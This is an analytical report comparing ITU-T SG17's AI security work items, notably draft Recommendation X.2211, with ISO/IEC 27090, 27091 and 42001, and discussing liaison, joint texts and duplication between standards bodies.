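The SG17 work programme entry for X.aaia-sec, ITU's *Security framework and technical requirements for autonomous AI agents* (2026), shows how SG17 coordinates with other groups on a single document. SG17 registered the item on 10 June 2026 and plans to finish it at the end of 2028. Its supporters are the Chinese companies China Telecom, China Mobile, China Unicom and ZTE, and the South Korean research institute ETRI. The entry lists eight groups for liaison: three other ITU-T study groups, ETSI's committee on securing AI, SC 27, SC 42, an IETF security group and CEN-CENELEC JTC 21. It gives no equivalent ISO/IEC number.

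The cooperation guide calls this liaison mode. SC 27 and SC 42 do not have to reply to SG17's letters, and SG17 does not need their consent to start, change or approve the document. The listing also does not prevent SC 27 from starting a standard on the same subject. In practice, the listing's value depends on when SG17 writes to the two subcommittees and whether anyone there has time to read the draft.

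ITU's *LS on SG17 new work item XSTR.sem-AIA* (2026) is a typical short notification. In it, SG17 told the IETF in February 2026 about a planned technical report on evaluating the security of AI agents. SG17 attached the proposal, described the scope and said it would appreciate close collaboration with eight bodies, including SC 27 and SC 42. It had already established the work item in December 2025, and it sent the letter for information, without a deadline.

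The content week in April 2026 allowed SG17 to give earlier warning of new work. SG17 provisionally accepted 11 new items under Question 7, nearly all about AI, and prepared a letter on each, according to ITU's summary. The items still needed confirmation in June, so recipients had about two months to object or suggest changes. SG17 confirmed all 11. The summary doesn't name the recipients, so it is unclear how many of the letters went to SC 27 or SC 42.

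Liaison partners also vary from item to item. For an item on AI agents in public health services, SG17 names SC 27 but not SC 42. For ITU's *Benefits and challenges of AI-enabled security for IMT-2030 networks*, a report on future mobile networks, it names only SG13 and two groups in 3GPP, the organisation that writes mobile network standards. This is reasonable for such a specialised subject. SG17 lists no partner for ITU's *AI security management framework*, which is harder to explain because SC 27 and SC 42 both have standards on closely related subjects.

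### The joint texts of the same months

While its AI programme grew, SG17 completed three common texts with SC 27:

| Subject | Recommendation | ISO/IEC standard | ITU-T approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security controls for cloud services | X.1631, revised | 27017 | December 2025 |
| Protection of personal data | X.1058, revised | 29151 | 6 February 2026 |
| Framework for age assurance systems | X.1901, new | 27566-1 | 9 April 2026 |

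SG17 scheduled a special online plenary for each of the second and third texts instead of waiting for its regular plenary in June, which brought approval forward by about four months for X.1058 and two for X.1901. After the February meeting, SG17 reported the approval of X.1058 to SC 27's Working Group 5 and ISO's central secretariat in a letter listed by ITU (2026). As is usual for a joint text, the new X.1058 is "only available through payment", according to ITU's *Recommandation X.1058* (2026).

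X.1901 covers age assurance, which means checking or estimating whether a person is old enough to use a service. It is the best comparison for AI because it was a new subject for SG17 rather than a revision of an old joint standard. SG17 registered the item in April 2025 as a joint project with SC 27 to develop ISO/IEC 27566, according to ITU's summary of that meeting. It approved the text less than a year later. That speed is partly misleading, because the project already had an ISO/IEC number and SG17 evidently joined work that SC 27 had already started. In June 2026 SG17 added work items for a second and a third part.

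The committees can therefore still start a joint text when they want one. SG17 began 11 AI items at the same meeting as X.1901 and gave none of them an ISO/IEC equivalent. The AI items it started in December 2025 and June 2026 have none either. In the June summary, the column for equivalent standards is empty for all four determined AI Recommendations, but it lists ISO/IEC numbers for two texts in the family of X.509, the certificate standard that SG17 maintains with SC 6.

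The approval route does not explain the difference. SG17 plans 12 of Question 16's 18 new items as Recommendations under TAP and the other six as technical reports. All three joint texts with SC 27 also went through TAP.

Subject matter better explains many of the items. SC 27 may not need a standard on AI in mobile networks or on a particular agent framework, and a joint project would take up both sides' time. This explanation is weaker for general documents on AI security, where SG17 and SC 27 address many of the same threats and the same organisations could use both texts.

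## 2026: ISO/IEC 27090 and draft Recommendation X.2211 compared

The work of SG17 and SC 27 overlaps most in two general documents on securing AI systems. SG17 determined X.2211, its draft Recommendation on security requirements for AI systems, on 10 June 2026. ISO published ISO/IEC 27090, SC 27's guidance on threats to AI systems, on 14 October (ISO, 2026). The two documents cover many of the same attacks, but SG17 presents X.2211 as an addition to SC 27's guidance.

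### ISO/IEC 27090: four years from start to publication

SC 27 began ISO/IEC 27090 in 2022 and closed the vote on the committee draft in March 2024. ISO (2025) put the 46-page public draft on sale in April 2025. ISO (2026) registered the final draft on 12 March 2026, seven months before publication.

The title of ISO/IEC 27090 changed twice. The public draft was titled "Guidance for addressing security threats to artificial intelligence systems". SC 27 later added "and compromises" after "threats", then dropped "Guidance for" in the June 2026 edition of the final draft. The second change made little practical difference, because ISO's abstract still describes the content as guidance.

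The change of scope matters more. The public draft covered security threats and "failures" in AI systems, whereas the published standard covers threats and compromises "specific to" AI. Unlike a failure, a compromise normally means that somebody has interfered with the system. The consultant's review in ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090* criticises the published text for largely disregarding design flaws, bugs, power problems and insiders.

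The standard covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoned data, inputs crafted to mislead a model, model theft and prompt injection. Each gets about a page on how the attack works, what it can do to the organisation, and how to detect and mitigate it. A separate clause covers how mitigations interact, since a measure against one attack can weaken the defence against another. Annexes map the attacks to life-cycle stages and the assets at risk, and one annex covers federated machine learning, the subject of SG17's draft X.2212.

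SC 27 left out the use of AI by attackers and the use of AI for defence. SG17's Question 16/17 covers both, so on those topics the two programmes complement each other.

### X.2211: requirements on top of SC 27's advice

X.2211 has four supporters, all South Korean: the government, Soonchunhyang University, the research institute ETRI and the internet security agency KISA. SG17's work programme entry, ITU's *Security requirements for artificial intelligence systems* (2023), also lists SC 27, SC 42, SG13 and ETSI's AI security group as liaison partners.

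SG17 has not yet approved the text. As of 15 October 2026, the entry still showed it as determined. As of 26 November, ITU's *Circulars* included the notice that opened the consultation of Member States on X.2211 and 18 other drafts, but no notice of approval. SG17 will probably decide at its next full meeting, from 20 to 29 January 2027. The draft could still be rejected, as the watermarking text X.2210 was in June.

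The draft divides the life of an AI system into six stages, adapted from the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries:

- planning
- data preparation
- model design
- model training and development
- deployment
- operation, monitoring and maintenance

According to the entry's summary, SG17 wants to provide detailed requirements "in addition to the high-level mitigations" of ISO/IEC 27090. It bases them on the model of an AI system in ISO/IEC 27091, SC 27's guidance on privacy in AI. ISO (2025) describes ISO/IEC 27091 as helping organisations identify, evaluate and treat privacy risks throughout the life cycle. ISO/IEC 27091 also covers some attacks, including poisoning and the extraction of training data, as well as the insider risk that the review found missing from ISO/IEC 27090. A privacy standard is a reasonable starting point for a security text because both kinds of analysis depend on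 knowing where data enters and leaves the system.

Outsiders cannot easily judge whether X.2211 is more detailed than ISO/IEC 27090, because ITU (2026) restricts the determined text to members. An early version is public in *Security requirements for AI systems*, which Park (2024) presented at SG17's workshop in February 2024. It assigned duties to managers, model architects, data scientists, developers and operators, but many of the duties were very general. For example, developers had to "apply mitigation techniques against model extraction attacks", but the slides included no specific techniques. On this evidence, ISO/IEC 27090 was the more detailed document, with a page per threat. However, the slides were abridged, and SG17 had more than two years to improve the text before determining it.

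The early draft was also broader. Its list of threats included biased algorithms, unbalanced training data and models whose decisions nobody can explain, none of which needs an attacker. It listed "training data poisoning" and "contaminated or distorted data" separately, with no evident difference. SG17 may have corrected this since.

### What a bibliographic reference binds

In the summary of X.2211, SG17 cites both SC 27 standards with the prefix "b-", which ITU-T uses for background reading listed in the bibliography. Only a normative reference would make the cited provisions part of the Recommendation, so a company could comply with X.2211 without buying or applying ISO/IEC 27090.

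SC 27 can also revise its standards without SG17's consent, and the requirements in X.2211 would stay the same, so the documents could become inconsistent. If SC 27 changed the system model in ISO/IEC 27091, the two committees would describe AI systems differently until SG17 revised its text. If SC 27 added detailed measures to ISO/IEC 27090, SG17 would have less reason to have X.2211, though the Recommendation would remain in force.

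The risk from ISO/IEC 27090 is small for now, because SG17 determined X.2211 when SC 27's standard was already a final draft, and final drafts rarely change in substance. ISO/IEC 27091 was less settled. ISO27001security called it "essentially complete", but national bodies still had until the end of February 2026 to vote on the draft, and their comments could have led to changes. A common text would have avoided the problem but would have required approving every change twice.

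### The two texts beside ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is about how an organisation manages AI, so it overlaps less with the other two than they do with each other.

| | ISO/IEC 27090 | X.2211 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status, November 2026 | Published | Determined | Published |
| Audience | Organisations that develop or use AI | Organisations involved in any stage of the AI life cycle | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI |
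| Type of provision | Guidance | Security requirements | Management requirements |
| Detail on attacks | About a page per threat | Short requirements by stage in the 2024 draft | Some threats named, no technical methods |
| Certification | Not designed for it | No scheme announced | Yes, for the management system |
| Price | Sold | Free after approval, under ITU-T's usual policy | Sold |

ISO/IEC 27090 contains only advice, so it gives an auditor no requirements to check against. X.2211 could in principle support a certificate for an AI system, especially since Question 16/17 plans tools to assess and certify security. But its requirements would have to be precise enough for two auditors to reach the same verdict, and most of those in the 2024 draft were not.

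ISO (2026) offered the final draft of ISO/IEC 27090 through the German standards body DIN at prices starting from €233.60. A bank can easily afford this, but it is an obstacle for a student or a small company that needs several standards.

### One attack under all three documents

Suppose a bank trains its loan-scoring model on repayment records from an outside supplier. A fraudster has slipped in several thousand false records in which borrowers with a certain employer code always repay. Once the model is in use, the fraudster's accomplices enter that code and get their loans. The bank, the fraud and the bank's tests are invented, but the provisions come from the documents.

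Under ISO/IEC 42001, the bank would record where the data came from, set quality requirements and agree on responsibilities with the supplier. An auditor can check all of this, but the bank could pass the audit with the false records still in its data.

ISO/IEC 27090 is more useful to the bank's security team. Its guidance on poisoning covers the signs of an attack and possible countermeasures, and the annex shows which stages and assets are exposed. The team might then train the model twice, with and without the supplier's records, and look for groups of applicants whose scores jump. That test would probably expose the employer code. But the standard is guidance, so it does not require the bank to run any test.

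The 2024 draft of X.2211 would require the bank to act against poisoning, which Park marked as a threat in three of the six stages. Data scientists would have to check for abnormal data, prepare countermeasures against poisoning, protect the training data from unauthorised changes and store it securely, for example in encrypted databases with restricted access. Secure storage wouldn't help this bank, because the records were already false when they arrived. Checking for abnormal data might help, but the slides included no test for it, and each false record could look normal on its own.

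The bank could therefore satisfy all three documents with one investigation. The extra work is mostly reading them and showing which evidence meets which provision. Each further text adds to that work, and bodies other than SG17 and SC 27 are writing them too. ETSI's standard EN 304 223, published in January 2026, also covers data poisoning and contains 13 principles in five phases, according to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems*. A draft European standard, described in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, is meant to provide objective criteria for whether a measure against such attacks is adequate. The bank would probably find this the most useful addition, because the other documents leave that decision to its own judgement.

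### SG17's planned management framework

A second SG17 project close to JTC 1's work is XSTR.AIsmf, a technical report on an AI security management framework. Brazil, Egypt and Malaysia support the project, and the report is due in January 2027. SG17 plans for the report to cover governance, risk assessment and security controls during the development of AI systems. ISO/IEC 42001 already covers governance, risk assessment and controls for AI, and ISO/IEC 27001 covers them for information security.

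The overlap in subject looks greater here than between X.2211 and ISO/IEC 27090, where SG17 at least explains what it wants to add. ITU's entry for XSTR.AIsmf mentions neither ISO/IEC standard and lists no liaison with SC 27. The missing liaison is especially surprising because the project belongs to Question 3, which has long worked jointly with that subcommittee. SG17 also risks repeating itself, since its 2022 technical report dealt with managing the security of AI.

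Even so, the framework is unlikely to compete with the ISO/IEC standards in the market, because a technical report contains no requirements to certify against. ISO/IEC 27001 had more than 50,000 certificates in over 140 countries in a 2021 survey cited by ISO (2022). XSTR.AIsmf could be a useful free introduction for organisations that can't afford a full management system, and it would help them more if SG17 mapped the framework's controls to those in the two standards.

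### The case against parallel texts

In *What's the point of the ITU in cybersecurity?*, a November 2025 TelecomTV interview, SG17's chair, Arnaud Taddei of Broadcom, acknowledged that some standards bodies had started similar work because generative AI and then AI agents had arrived too fast for them to coordinate. He said SG17 was dealing with this by leaving some topics to other bodies and by working with ETSI, possibly on a common text. He also named the IETF as a partner, but didn't mention SC 27 or SC 42.

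The most practical objection is the growing burden on experts, which ITU's world assembly noted in 2024. Korean and Chinese experts who work on X.2211 have less time for ISO/IEC 27090. Taddei would presumably reply that SG17 attracts new people. He told TelecomTV that Amazon and Cognizant had joined and that Google had proposed its first work items. This helps only if those companies send additional staff instead of moving them from other committees.

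Taddei also described how SG17 once avoided duplication. Staff at Symantec and a group of Japanese companies had separately written guides to organising a cyber defence centre. A rapporteur from NEC saw both and brought the two groups together. By Taddei's account the texts differed by only 1%, so SG17 merged them into Recommendation X.1060. Someone who sits on both SG17 and SC 27 could do the same for AI, but merging is much harder once each committee has finished its text.

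Differences in terminology are a smaller problem. SG17's 2022 report divides the life cycle into four phases, X.2211 into six stages and ETSI's standard into five phases. SC 27 based the life cycle in ISO/IEC 27090 on two other ISO/IEC standards. These differences are most likely to cause trouble in contracts, for instance if a customer demands evidence from the "model design" stage and the supplier organises its work differently. A table of equivalents would solve most of the problem.

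Parallel committees also let governments and companies choose the forum that suits them. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House listed ITU among international bodies with AI initiatives. It complained that too many of these efforts favoured burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or were influenced by Chinese companies seeking to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It didn't complain about duplication or mention X.2211. Taddei said China had asked him to promote SG17 in the West because it needed evidence that the group's standards were global. But he also said that the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom had helped China to establish AI work items because the proposals were good.

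### The case for them

Taddei argues that telecommunications companies have their own reasons to standardise AI, because they run networks too complex to manage by hand, were early to automate them and sell AI services to other businesses. Patrick Donegan, the analyst who interviewed him, doubted that the industry should play such a large role when the leading AI developers have little to do with telecoms. Taddei's argument is a good case for SG17's items on mobile networks but a much weaker one for X.2211, whose published summary is about AI systems in all industries.

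Free access is a better argument for a separate text. If SG17 approves X.2211, anyone should be able to download it, whereas a common text with SC 27 would probably have been for sale. But SC 27 was more open than SG17 during drafting. Anyone could buy the public draft of ISO/IEC 27090, and in Germany the public could comment on it until 9 July 2025, according to ISO (2025). Only ITU members have had free access to the draft of X.2211, at the stage when outsiders' comments could still have improved it.

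Access matters most in developing countries. Donegan said he had covered cybersecurity for more than ten years without hearing of anyone using X.1060. Taddei answered that about 30% of African countries had started to adopt it, with help from Japan, and that Western countries already had their own arrangements. Both may be right, because they were talking about different markets, but the 30% figure comes from Taddei, the chair, who helped to create the standard. Developing countries are more closely connected to XSTR.AIsmf, which Brazil, Egypt and Malaysia support, than to X.2211.

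Critics often complain that ISO is slow. ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090* cites ISO/IEC 27090 as an example, since SC 27 began it in the year ChatGPT appeared, and attributes the delay to the effort of getting everyone to agree on something worthwhile. SG17 hasn't been much faster. It registered X.2211 in September 2023, so approval in January 2027 would come after three years and four months, and ISO/IEC 27090 is already out. Joint work needn't be slower either, as SG17 approved the age-assurance text less than a year after joining SC 27's project.

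### Overlap and conflict

X.2211 and ISO/IEC 27090 overlap in subject, but nobody appears to have documented a conflict that would prevent an organisation from complying with both. Such a conflict is hardly possible, because ISO/IEC 27090 contains no requirements for X.2211 to contradict. ISO/IEC 42001 does contain requirements, but they concern how an organisation makes and checks its decisions, and leave it free to adopt the measures in X.2211.

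The advice could still conflict. The 2024 draft of X.2211 required operators to tell users how the service's decisions affect them, while an organisation worried about model theft has a reason to reveal as little as possible about how its model works. An operator could probably do both by explaining decisions in general terms, but neither committee has published guidance on how to reconcile X.2211 with ISO/IEC 27090.

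The lack of documented conflicts is weak evidence that none exist, since only ITU members can compare the determined text of X.2211 with the published ISO/IEC 27090. SC 27 and SC 42 could have their experts make that comparison before SG17 meets in January. Once SG17 approves X.2211, correcting a contradiction would require an amendment or a new edition.
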